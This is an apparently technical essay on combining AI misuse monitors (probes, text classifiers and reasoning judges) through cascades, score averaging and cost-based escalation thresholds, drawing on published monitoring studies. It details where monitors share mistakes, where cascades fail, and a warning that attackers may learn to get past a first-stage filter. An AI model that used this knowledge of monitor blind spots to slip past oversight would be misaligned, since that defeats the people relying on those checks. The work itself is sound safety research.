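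Another measure is agreement beyond chance. Two monitors that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% without having anything in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

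Here "observed" is the share of cases on which both monitors are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if they erred independently. For monitors with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected share is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Error consistency is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the monitors err on exactly the same cases. If both monitors are 90% accurate, routing can raise accuracy by at most 9 points at an error consistency of 0 and 4.5 points at 0.5.

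Goel and colleagues also extend the measure to probabilities, so that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 no longer count as a complete disagreement.

Error consistency between the testers and the classifier was only 0.02, so by that measure their errors were almost independent. Yet a tester could add almost nothing to the classifier. To help, the less accurate monitor has to be reasonably accurate as well as make different mistakes.

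Rank correlation has the same limitation. It compares how two monitors rank the same inputs, so it doesn't need thresholds or labels. But a useless scorer that returned random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with any judge.

### Evidence that probes and text classifiers err differently

The best-known evidence that monitors make different mistakes is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Cunningham and colleagues compared three monitors on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons-related information out of a model. One was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were external classifiers, separate language models fine-tuned to score the text, one about a third the size of the other. Each monitor had a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations.

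The probe's ranking of the attempts was less correlated with the larger external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings were with each other. The researchers then averaged the monitors' log odds in pairs:

combined score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score

The probe and the larger external classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose each α on the test data, which flatters every pair, but equal weights were almost as good for the winning one. (The production system also weights the two almost equally.)

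The researchers credit the gain to complementary signals. The monitors learned from similar data, so their signals may differ because the probe reads activations while the external classifiers read text. But accuracy could explain part of the result, because the winning pair also had the more accurate monitors. On its own, the probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one.

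Averaging the two monitors' scores can do better than perfect routing, because a router can only choose between their verdicts. Suppose an attack scores just below the threshold on both monitors. Both clear it, so no router can catch it. But if few harmless conversations score that high on both, the threshold for the average can be set low enough to flag the attack. A combined score can therefore exceed the limit that the joint-outcome table sets for a router. Averaging a judge's scores with and without reasoning, which helped on CovidQA, can work the same way.

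In their 2025 study of reused representations, Cunningham and colleagues found a gain without any averaging. They put a first stage that takes little compute, such as a probe, in front of their strongest and most compute-intensive classifier. The first stage cleared every prompt that scored below a threshold, and the strong classifier alone decided the rest. Over some range of thresholds, the cascade often did slightly better than the strong classifier by itself.

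A weaker filter can help a stronger classifier by clearing some of the harmless cases the classifier would wrongly flag, as the fast scorer did with the scratch folder. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. If the filter clears eight of those 20 false alarms and only one of the 90 catches, the false positive rate falls from 2% to 1.2% and recall falls by one point. The developer can then loosen the classifier's threshold so that it flags more prompts, which may recover more recall than the filter lost.

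The researchers think the improvement came from uncorrelated errors, but they inferred this from the improvement itself and did not report a table showing how often both monitors, only one, or neither was right. They also warn that the gain on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers who learn to get past the first stage. Kramár and colleagues also report a lower error for a probe backed by a language model than for either alone, though with wide error bars.

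A newer comparison suggests that each kind of monitor has its own strengths. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads activations at every token and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They tested it on long records of agents' work, split into single requests, actions and explanations. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a language model that scored each piece in one call, caught 72.7%. In one record, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing data as routine offboarding. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's command, and Kimi K3 flagged neither.

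On isolated requests the order reversed, and all three language models narrowly beat the probe at false positive rates below 10%. At the fixed 5% setting, the probe caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. Differences between kinds of input are encouraging for a hybrid, because a system can easily tell a long session from a single request. However, these are totals for each monitor, so we can't tell from them how many of the probe's misses the language models would have caught.

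None of this evidence settles whether reasoning judges make different mistakes from probes. The text monitors in the two Anthropic studies were classifiers that wrote no reasoning. No public study seems to report how often a probe and a reasoning judge both err, and how often only one or the other does, on the same harmful and harmless inputs to an AI system.

### Evidence that models share their mistakes

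Other studies have found less independence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares activation probes with monitors that read text, on the same claims. The probes were wrong together less often than the text-reading monitors, but this was because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The same problem complicates the result in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Two good monitors will share few mistakes because each makes few, so a fair test of independence has to correct for accuracy.

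Goel and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of 130 language models overlapped, after correcting for chance, on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If the trend extends to monitoring, replacing both monitors with better ones may mean that each catches a smaller share of the other's mistakes.

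In the same study, nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. A judge whose mistakes resemble those of the model it monitors may therefore be too lenient with it, although marking answers is a different task from detecting harm.

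Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between pairs of judges' errors:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was practically no more accurate than the best single judge on that dataset, and was less accurate on two others. The judges still shared errors when asked to reason step by step. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent votes, and finds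 that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

These panels consist of language models that read the same text, so the results apply most directly to a hybrid of a one-token filter and a judge. They apply less directly to a hybrid with a probe, which at least reads something other than the text. In general, the best combinations join monitors that are individually strong and weakly correlated, as *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* also concludes from tests on code.

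### Cascades that gained nothing

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested whether cascades improve accuracy in practice. Their first stages were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer in one pass and write no text, much like a fast scorer. The tasks were 2,000 workflow decisions, on matters such as invoices and security incidents, and 600 user requests to sort into 150 categories. A cascade escalated the decisions on which the first stage had low confidence, with the threshold set on separate data. Its accuracy follows an exact identity:

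cascade accuracy = A₁ + e × Δ

A₁ is the first stage's accuracy, e is the share of decisions it escalates, and Δ is how much more accurate the second stage is than the first on those decisions. The two stages together are more accurate than the second stage alone only if the first stage is more accurate than the second on the decisions it keeps.

In one cascade, a small model with 86.3% accuracy escalated a quarter of the sorting requests to a model with 91.3% accuracy, and together they reached 92.7%. The identity implies that the second model was about 26 points more accurate on the escalated requests, while the first was about two points more accurate on the rest. The small model was derived from one trained on this task, which probably explains its lead on the requests it kept. But the cascade got only eight more of the 600 requests right than the second model alone, a difference that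 could be chance. The clearer benefit was that the cascade cost 43% as much as using the second model alone.

The benchmark reports results for 45 cascades with Qwen models as the second stage. For 41 of them, the 95% interval for the difference between the cascade and the better of its two stages alone included zero. Of the other four, two scored 0.2 points lower than the better stage and two scored higher. With 45 intervals, about two would exclude zero by chance alone.

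The larger gain, 5.3 points, came from a cascade of two models that were each about 68% accurate on the sorting task. But the scoring program had rejected 160 of the second stage's 600 replies because their answers were in the wrong format. Once the researchers accepted those replies, the second stage alone was 90.7% accurate, far above the cascade's 73.8%, so the first stage had mostly been making up for a formatting fault. The other gain was 2.2 points, from a cascade that cost more than twice as much as its second stage alone.

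This is weaker evidence against hybrids than it may appear, because the benchmark measures accuracy on everyday decisions, not recall of rare harm at a strict false positive rate, and none of the Qwen second stages reasoned before answering. A cascade can also fail either because the models make the same mistakes or because they make different ones that the first stage's confidence doesn't help to locate.

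### When the mistakes differ but are hard to find

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) gives an example of the second problem, from the detection of money laundering. It compares a trained classifier with GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI. The table counts the transactions that only one of them judged correctly. (The researchers selected the cases, so the proportions don't match ordinary traffic.)

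| | Illicit | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier was right | 59 | 2,064 |
| Only the language model was right | 410 | 23 |

The two monitors make different mistakes, and a perfect router could correct 433 of the classifier's errors. Simple rules for combining them do much worse. Flagging a transaction whenever either monitor does would catch 410 more illicit transactions than the classifier alone, but would add 2,064 false alarms, about five for each extra catch. If the language model reviewed only the classifier's flags, it would remove 23 false alarms but also dismiss 59 correct flags.

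The classifier's score is not an obvious way to tell which monitor is right when they disagree. It averaged 0.08 on the transactions that only the classifier got right and 0.13 on those that only the language model got right, both far below the flagging threshold of 0.80. Individual scores might still separate the two groups, but a developer would need to confirm that, or find another signal, before letting the language model overrule the classifier, because the language model was right only about one time in six when it flagged a transaction that the classifier had cleared.

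## Deciding which inputs the reasoning judge should see

Dividing the inputs between two monitors can work better than the simplest approach, which is to run the one that performs better at the required operating point on every input. How to divide them depends on the consequences of errors and on how well the judge performs on the inputs it receives.

### Choosing one monitor for everything

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use costs to choose between operating points. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and π the base rate. The average cost is then

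cost per input = π × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F

Moving to a looser operating point raises both recall and FPR. The move pays only if the line between the two points on the ROC plot is steeper than

(1 − π)F ÷ (πM)

Suppose that one monitor has 40% recall at 1% FPR, another has 80% recall at 10% FPR, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The second monitor adds 40 points of recall and 9 points of FPR, so it is the better choice only if more than about 2.2% of traffic is harmful. If less than about 0.25% is harmful, flagging nothing is better than using either monitor, because even the stricter monitor's false alarms outweigh the misses it prevents. A developer whose harmful traffic is rarer than that needs an even stricter threshold, unless misses are far worse than assumed here.

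The ROC convex hull shows which operating points are worth considering. It is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of all the available points on a plot, from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A point below the hull is never the best choice, whatever the base rate and however one weighs misses against false alarms.

One classifier is rarely best along the whole hull. Provost and Fawcett compared several learning methods on ten public datasets and found a clear overall winner on only one. They also cite a study of six medical datasets that found none.

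A developer can reach any point on a straight edge of the hull by choosing at random between the monitors at its two ends. Flipping a fair coin for each input in the example gives an FPR of 5.5% and a recall of 60%, halfway between the two points. To meet a 2% limit, the developer would use the looser monitor on one input in nine, for a recall of 44%. (Flagging a random half of a judge's tied scores also works this way. It mixes the judge with a monitor that flags nothing.)

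Randomly mixing two monitors can even beat both of them at their own intermediate thresholds. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 of the positives at the top, the second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and each orders the rest at random. Flagging the top 50 cases on either list catches 62.5% of the positives with an FPR of 37.5%. Flipping a coin to decide whether to flag only the first list's top 20 or all but the second list's bottom 20 catches 70% with an FPR of 30%.

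### Why routing can beat a coin flip

A coin flip chooses between two operating points without using any information about the input. Suppose the two operating points in the earlier example are a strict and a loose threshold on one fast scorer, and the developer tests both on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. The strict threshold flags 40 harmful and 10 harmless inputs, and the loose one flags 80 harmful and 100 harmless inputs. The thresholds therefore give different results on 40 harmful and 90 harmless inputs, and choosing between them by coin flip flags, on average, half of each group.

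The developer could instead send those 130 inputs to a judge. If the judge catches 36 of the 40 harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 of the 90 harmless ones, the results are as follows.

| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 40% | 1% |
| Loose threshold | 80% | 10% |
| Coin flip between them | 60% | 5.5% |
| Judge decides where they disagree | 76% | 1.5% |

The judge doesn't have to be this good. Any judge whose recall is higher than its FPR on the 130 inputs it receives gives a point above the line that mixing can reach. A coin's recall equals its FPR, since it flags harmful and harmless inputs equally often. In Provost and Fawcett's ranking example, by contrast, neither method provides any information about the 60 cases in the middle, so routing those cases between the two would gain nothing over the coin.

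### Classifiers that may decline to decide

Statistical work on passing on difficult cases began with classifiers that could decline to answer. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when they should. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for declining, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − d. With two classes and d = 0.1, it declines whenever the probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. That range is centered on 50% because Chow's rule, in this form, gives both kinds of error the same penalty.

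It is often unclear how much to penalize a classifier for declining to decide an input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The paper instead describes a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it decides, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). A developer can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk.

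Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate, then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep a network's errors below it. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. With a 1% target, it decided 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it decided 96%.

The method leaves a safety margin, because the error rate on a sample is only an estimate. If the classifier makes k errors on m decided cases, the upper limit b on its true error rate solves

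Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, for j from 0 to k

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Setting b and δ both to 5% gives the minimum of 59 cases in Gao's formula. The method tries several thresholds in turn, so it divides δ by the number of tries.

The developer should set separate limits on the share of harmful inputs that the fast scorer clears and the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, a scorer that allows everything has full coverage and a selective risk of only 0.1%, but misses every harmful input.

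Selective classification also leaves out what happens to the inputs the classifier declines. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, point out that Chow's rule corresponds to a second decider that is always right. Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, studied second stages that make mistakes, such as a slower scanner that checks people for explosives after an infrared camera has checked them. They replace the fixed penalty d with the expected penalty from everything that follows, including the second stage's errors. The same substitution gives the thresholds for a fast scorer and a judge.

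### Deriving the two thresholds

Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, given its fast score, and let c be the cost of running the judge once. The system has three options:

- Allowing the input costs pM on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − p)F.
- Escalating it costs c + p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fF, which is the price of the judge plus the expected cost of its misses and false alarms.

Setting the cost of escalating below the cost of allowing and solving for p gives the lower threshold. Escalating beats allowing when

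p > (c + fF) ÷ (rM + fF)

The same comparison with blocking gives the upper threshold. Escalating beats blocking when

p < ((1 − f)F − c) ÷ ((1 − f)F + (1 − r)M)

The escalation band is the range between the two thresholds. Suppose that a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a judge call costs 0.05. If the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the band runs from about 0.6% to 48%. The table shows how the band changes for different judges.

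| Judge's recall | Judge's FPR | Cost per call | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.05% and 99.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% and 48% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.9% and 19% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.05 | 3.3% and 41% |
| 90% | 5% | 1 | 1.7% and 44% |

More missed harm from the judge mainly lowers the upper threshold, while more false alarms mainly raise the lower threshold. The judge's mistakes matter more here than its price. At a 5% false positive rate, its false alarms add an average loss of 0.5 per harmless input, ten times the price of the call, so even a free judge would only reduce the lower threshold from 0.61% to 0.55%.

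Blocking an input with a 60% chance of harm is better here than escalating it to a judge with 90% recall. Blocking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while escalating has an expected loss of 0.05 + 6 + 0.2 = 6.25, nearly all of it from the 10% of harmful inputs that the judge would miss. If false alarms were worse, the judge should see more of the high-scoring inputs. If a false alarm were as bad as a miss, the upper threshold would be about 90%. Screening cascades, in which the judge reviews every flagged input, make most sense when false alarms are that bad or the judge misses very little.

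People often describe the escalated inputs as the uncertain middle, which suggests probabilities around 50%. Without a judge, the system should block an input when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which happens above

p = F ÷ (M + F)

In the example this is 9%. The judge is most valuable here because the fast scorer's two options have the same expected loss. If there is a band, it includes 9%, but it doesn't have to include 50%, and in the example it doesn't.

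At that point, escalating saves (r − f) × MF ÷ (M + F) before subtracting the cost of the judge call. With recall r of 90% and a false positive rate f of 5%, the saving is 7.7, so no input is worth escalating if a call costs more than that. If r equals f, the judge is no better than random guessing, and escalating saves nothing.

Many developers have a fixed amount of computation for the judge rather than a price per call. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any limit on the share of inputs escalated gives the same decisions as some value of c. A developer whose judge can check only 2% of traffic can therefore raise c in the formulas, which moves both thresholds toward 9%, until only 2% of traffic falls between them.

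The thresholds apply to the probability of harm in real traffic, which may differ greatly from the score. If the developer calibrated the scorer on a set in which half the inputs were harmful, but only 1 in 1,000 real inputs is, the actual odds of harm are about 1,000 times lower than the odds given by the score. A score of 50% then means a 0.1% chance of harm, and the band from 0.6% to 48% corresponds to scores from 86% to 99.9%. Escalating inputs with scores from 30% to 70% would send the judge only inputs that the system should allow without review.

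### Measuring the judge inside the band

The values of r and f must be measured on inputs inside the band, because a whole test set also includes the clearest cases, which the fast scorer would decide by itself. Suppose a judge catches 90 of 100 harmful test cases, and 70 of the 100 are obvious enough for the fast scorer to block. If the judge catches all 70, it catches only 20 of the 30 in the band, so r is 67%, not 90%. At 5% FPR, this lower r reduces the upper threshold from 48% to 22%.

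Inputs that are hard for a fast scorer may often be hard for the reasoning judge too, though not necessarily. Similarly, the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed were also harder for people.

Changing the thresholds changes which inputs are in the band, which changes r and f. The developer can measure r and f in a first band, recompute the thresholds, and repeat until the thresholds settle. Small samples make the estimates of r and f imprecise. With 20 catches out of 30, the 95% interval for r runs from about 49% to 81%, which puts the upper threshold between 16% and 33%. The lower threshold is less sensitive, ranging from 0.7% to 1.1%.

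### When the fast scorer's confidence is a poor guide

The formulas above use one r and one f for the whole band, but a judge may do well on some of the inputs in it and badly on others. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best rule when these can vary and all errors cost the same. An input x should go to the second model when

P(second model is right | x) − P(first model is right | x) > c

Most cascades use only the first model's confidence, escalating whatever it is unsure about. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works as well as comparing both models' chances of being right if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. The two orders match, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every input. Using confidence alone fails when the first model is unsure about inputs on which the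 second is no better.

The researchers tested three such cases with image classifiers. In one, the first model could recognize every kind of object in a large photo collection, while the second had trained on all the dog pictures but only a few of the others. The confidence rule sent the second model pictures of other objects, which it classified less accurately than the first model did. When the second model was trained on all the pictures, the confidence rule did about as well as the alternatives.

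In the next test, the researchers gave random labels to some classes of training images. Both models could only guess on those classes, so the confidence rule escalated images from them without any benefit. In the last test, some classes were much rarer in the training data than in the test data. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reliably identify them.

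Trapeznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when the second stage had different information from the first. They measured the share of cases that had to go to the second stage for the system to come close to the accuracy of using every measurement on every case. For a diabetes dataset, a confidence rule had to send 60% of cases, while a rule that took account of the second stage had to send 45%. The difference was larger for images of colon polyps (75% and 50%) and smaller for explosives scans (50% and 45%).

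In monitoring, the photo specialist is like a judge that understands shell commands but not text in a rare language, and the random labels are like cases where the policy is so vague that careful reviewers disagree. A fast scorer could give middling scores to both kinds of input, and escalating those inputs would cost money without improving the decisions.

As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the first model's outputs, whether the second model will correct it. The training target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right and 0 otherwise. The network helped in all three difficult settings, but even with two small hidden layers it could overfit badly when the second model's mistakes were hard to predict.

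The remedy may not transfer easily to a fast scorer that gives only one number. An image classifier gives a probability for every class, so the small network can learn that a picture probably shows a dog. A score of 0.3 doesn't show whether the input is a shell command or a paragraph in a rare language. The developer would have to supply that information separately, for instance by setting a different threshold for each language or tool. Thresholds could also differ between long sessions and single requests, since Alfano and colleagues found that different monitors did better on each.

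### Training the fast scorer to work with the judge

The methods described so far leave the fast scorer unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can specialize in the cases the expert gets wrong.

An example with two groups of cases illustrates the benefit. The expert is always right on the larger group, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes. If the classifier is trained on every case, it fits one line to both groups and separates the classes in neither. If it is trained together with a deferral rule, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

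The method adds "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. A fast scorer would then choose between allow, block and escalate, with probabilities q that sum to 1. For each training example, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log q(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, so training pushes the classifier to label the example correctly. When the expert was right, the classifier can reduce the loss by labeling the example correctly or by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with no limits on the model, minimizing the expected loss leads to the best rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

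A small probe is a very limited model, however. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimizing this loss, or several of its successors, over a restricted class of models is not guaranteed to find a model that makes no errors together with the expert, even if the class contains one.

Joint training also requires the judge's verdict on every training example, and the developer may have to repeat the training whenever the judge changes. With a separate scorer and two thresholds, the developer needs only new estimates of r and f when that happens.

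### Comparing two deciders at each score

Hospitals often can't retrain the AI systems they use. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built a system called CoDoC for this situation. It decides whether to accept an AI's reading of a medical image or leave the case to clinicians. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

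From these cases, CoDoC estimates how much more accurate the clinician is than the AI at each score, using a weight to balance missed disease against false alarms. It defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician has the advantage, typically in a middle range. In the notation above, CoDoC treats r and f as functions of the score rather than constants.

Very few cases share any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores. The alternative is to try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that did best on past cases, but many pairs tie when there is little data. The two approaches gave nearly identical results on large datasets, while the smoothed version did better on new cases when there were only 26 cancers to learn from.

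The table gives recall and FPR for some of the tests, in percent.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, UK | 67.6 / 3.9 | 64.9 / 6.1 | 68.3 / 3.1 |
| Breast cancer, US | 96.7 / 15.5 | 86.7 / 30.0 | 96.7 / 9.1 |
| Tuberculosis, AI no. 3 | 89.4 / 37.6 | 89.7 / 37.3 | 89.2 / 32.3 |
| Tuberculosis, AI no. 5 | 89.4 / 37.6 | 92.8 / 30.9 | 91.8 / 28.3 |

The UK test used scans from 25,856 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Two people normally read each scan there, and a third gives an opinion if needed. CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the rates in their results imply about 20%. The US recall figures are based on only about 30 cancers, but the false positive rates come from several thousand scans.

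CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the AI did worse than the human reader, although it had no information about age. So the score alone is sometimes enough to identify which groups of cases need the second decider.

For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC improved on three of the systems. For the two strongest, it reduced false positives only by missing slightly more cases. To see whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores directly on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it barely improved on those two systems.

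Developers of AI monitors could run the same check before building a hybrid. The joint-outcome table described earlier shows the most a perfect router could gain, but no real router knows which monitor is right. Developers can get a tighter limit by fitting the best possible score ranges to the test data, because this allows only rules that depend on the fast score. If that limit is barely above the better monitor's results, adjusting the thresholds won't help much, and the developer needs a different signal for routing.

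These were simulations on past cases, and the clinicians hadn't seen the AI's output. The false positive rates were also far too high for a monitor on ordinary traffic. But a later system for staging liver disease showed a similar division of strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early disease. Dividing the cases reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%.

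### Using both scores at once

Once the judge has run, the system has two scores and doesn't have to ignore the fast one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best way to combine them. For each pair of scores, the developer computes the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(both scores | harmful) ÷ P(both scores | harmless)

By the lemma, no rule based on the two scores has higher recall at a given FPR than flagging the pairs with the highest ratios first until the FPR limit is reached. Flagging a pair adds to both recall and FPR, and the pair's ratio is the recall gained per unit of FPR.

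This can help when a judge gives its false alarms the same top score as its correct flags. In the earlier example, a judge gave its top score to 80 of 100 harmful inputs and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose a fast scorer gives each of the same inputs either a high or a low score, as follows.

| Judge | Fast scorer | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | High | 50 | 4 | 125 |
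| Top score | Low | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| Near zero | High | 5 | 46 | 1.1 |
| Near zero | Low | 15 | 934 | 0.16 |

A 1% FPR allows ten false alarms. The system flags everything in the first row, which produces four false alarms, and a random 6/16 of the second row, which produces the other six. Recall is about 61%, compared with 40% for the judge alone and 11% for the fast scorer alone, if each also breaks ties at random. The fast scorer is much weaker than the judge here, but it separates the judge's correct flags from its mistakes.

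The lemma also shows when the judge is unnecessary. If the FPR limit were 0.4%, the system would flag only the first row. No verdict from the judge could put an input with a low fast score in that row, so the judge would need to check only the 105 inputs with high fast scores. In general, the judge is worth running only if its verdict could change the decision, so the fast scorer alone can decide on inputs with very low or very high fast scores.

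*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) applies the lemma with a budget for running monitors and acting on their flags. It reports more than twice the recall of a naive baseline in a code review setting.

The ratios are hard to estimate. If the developer divides each monitor's scores into ten ranges, there are 100 combinations, and 100 harmful test cases would leave many of them empty. A common shortcut is to compute a ratio for each monitor and multiply the two, which is the same as adding their logarithms. This is correct only if the scores are independent among harmful inputs and also among harmless ones. If both monitors react to the same alarming word, multiplying counts that evidence twice. Fitting a weight for each monitor's log odds can correct for some of the overlap, and it needs far less data than estimating a ratio for each of the 100 combinations.

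## Systems with two thresholds, where the judge handles the middle scores

In a two-threshold cascade, the fast scorer classifies inputs with very low or very high scores and sends the rest to a second monitor. McKenzie and colleagues tested a version of this on high-stakes conversations, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested another on requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither team varied how much the second monitor reasoned within a cascade, so their results are better evidence about dividing the work than about the effect of reasoning.

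### Escalating the scores nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the model's output or actions could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o wrote in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes but otherwise similar.

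The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets with about 6,500 inputs, including clinical notes, tool use, social media posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too. They dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced the rest so that half of each test set was high-stakes.

The best type of probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. Its average AUROC was 0.916, close to the 0.929 of Llama-3.3-70B when prompted to classify the same conversations. But at 1% FPR, recall was only 43% for the best probe and 55% for the best language model, so McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to work alone where false alarms affect users. A probe that only passes inputs on for a closer look can run at an FPR of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher.

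In their cascade, the probe first scores a batch of inputs, and the k% with scores nearest the median go to a language model. With k = 20, for example, these are the inputs between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The final score for an escalated input is the average of the two monitors' scores, and every other input keeps its probe score.

They used the median rather than 0.5 because their poorly calibrated probes mostly underestimated the stakes, so the score at which an input was equally likely to be high- or low-stakes was usually below 0.5. Finding that score exactly would require labels, but the median can be calculated from recent scores alone. The median was a sensible guess for that score on these test sets because half the inputs were high-stakes, and a good probe ranks most of those in the top half.

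Median routing works badly when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are harmful, a decent probe will rank nearly all of them in the top few thousand. Sending the middle 20% to the judge would then use its whole budget on 20,000 inputs, almost all of them harmless. A developer would do better to escalate inputs between, say, the 97th and 99.9th percentiles. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against median routing in a deployed system, but their reason is that a high-stakes flag would normally lead to further checks and not be the final decision.

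The team varied k, the percentage of inputs sent to the language model, from 10% to 100%. For every language model they plotted except the one that used the most compute, some combination of probe and language model had a higher AUROC than either alone. A fine-tuned Llama 8B did as well when it saw only the 40% of inputs with probe scores nearest the median as when it classified everything. Using the probe first typically matched a language model's performance with a third to a half of the compute. With the prompted Llama 70B, the cascade used a fraction of the compute and came close to the language model's performance but didn't exceed it.

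Even a fine-tuned Gemma 1B, which was worse than the probe, improved the probe's results, though a prompted version of the same model made them much worse. Some of these gains come from averaging rather than routing. At k = 100% there is no routing left, so any improvement over the language model comes from including the probe's score in the average. The cascade results are also AUROCs, so they don't show how much a cascade would help at 1% FPR.

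Averaging the probe's and judge's scores may suit a reasoning judge particularly well. If the judge's scores are all close to 0 or 1, they determine whether an escalated input's average is above or below 0.5, and the probe ranks the inputs that the judge scored the same. McKenzie and colleagues tested reasoning in their language models, but only outside the cascade. Reasoning raised the AUROC of Gemma 12B by 5 points and lowered that of Llama 70B by 4, while Llama 1B failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time.

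### Predicting where the judge will help

Closeness to the median measures the probe's uncertainty, but the judge may be no more accurate on the inputs where the probe is uncertain. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the first, the probe correctly gave a radiology report on an injured wrist a low score of 0.05. This was close to the batch median, so the median rule sent the report to Gemma 27B, which wrongly scored it near 1. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car tires, and the probe wrongly gave the request a score near 0. This was far enough from the median that the rule did not send the request to Gemma, which would have corrected the mistake.

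Pona and colleagues define the value of escalating an input as

value = P(correct label, by the judge) − P(correct label, by the probe)

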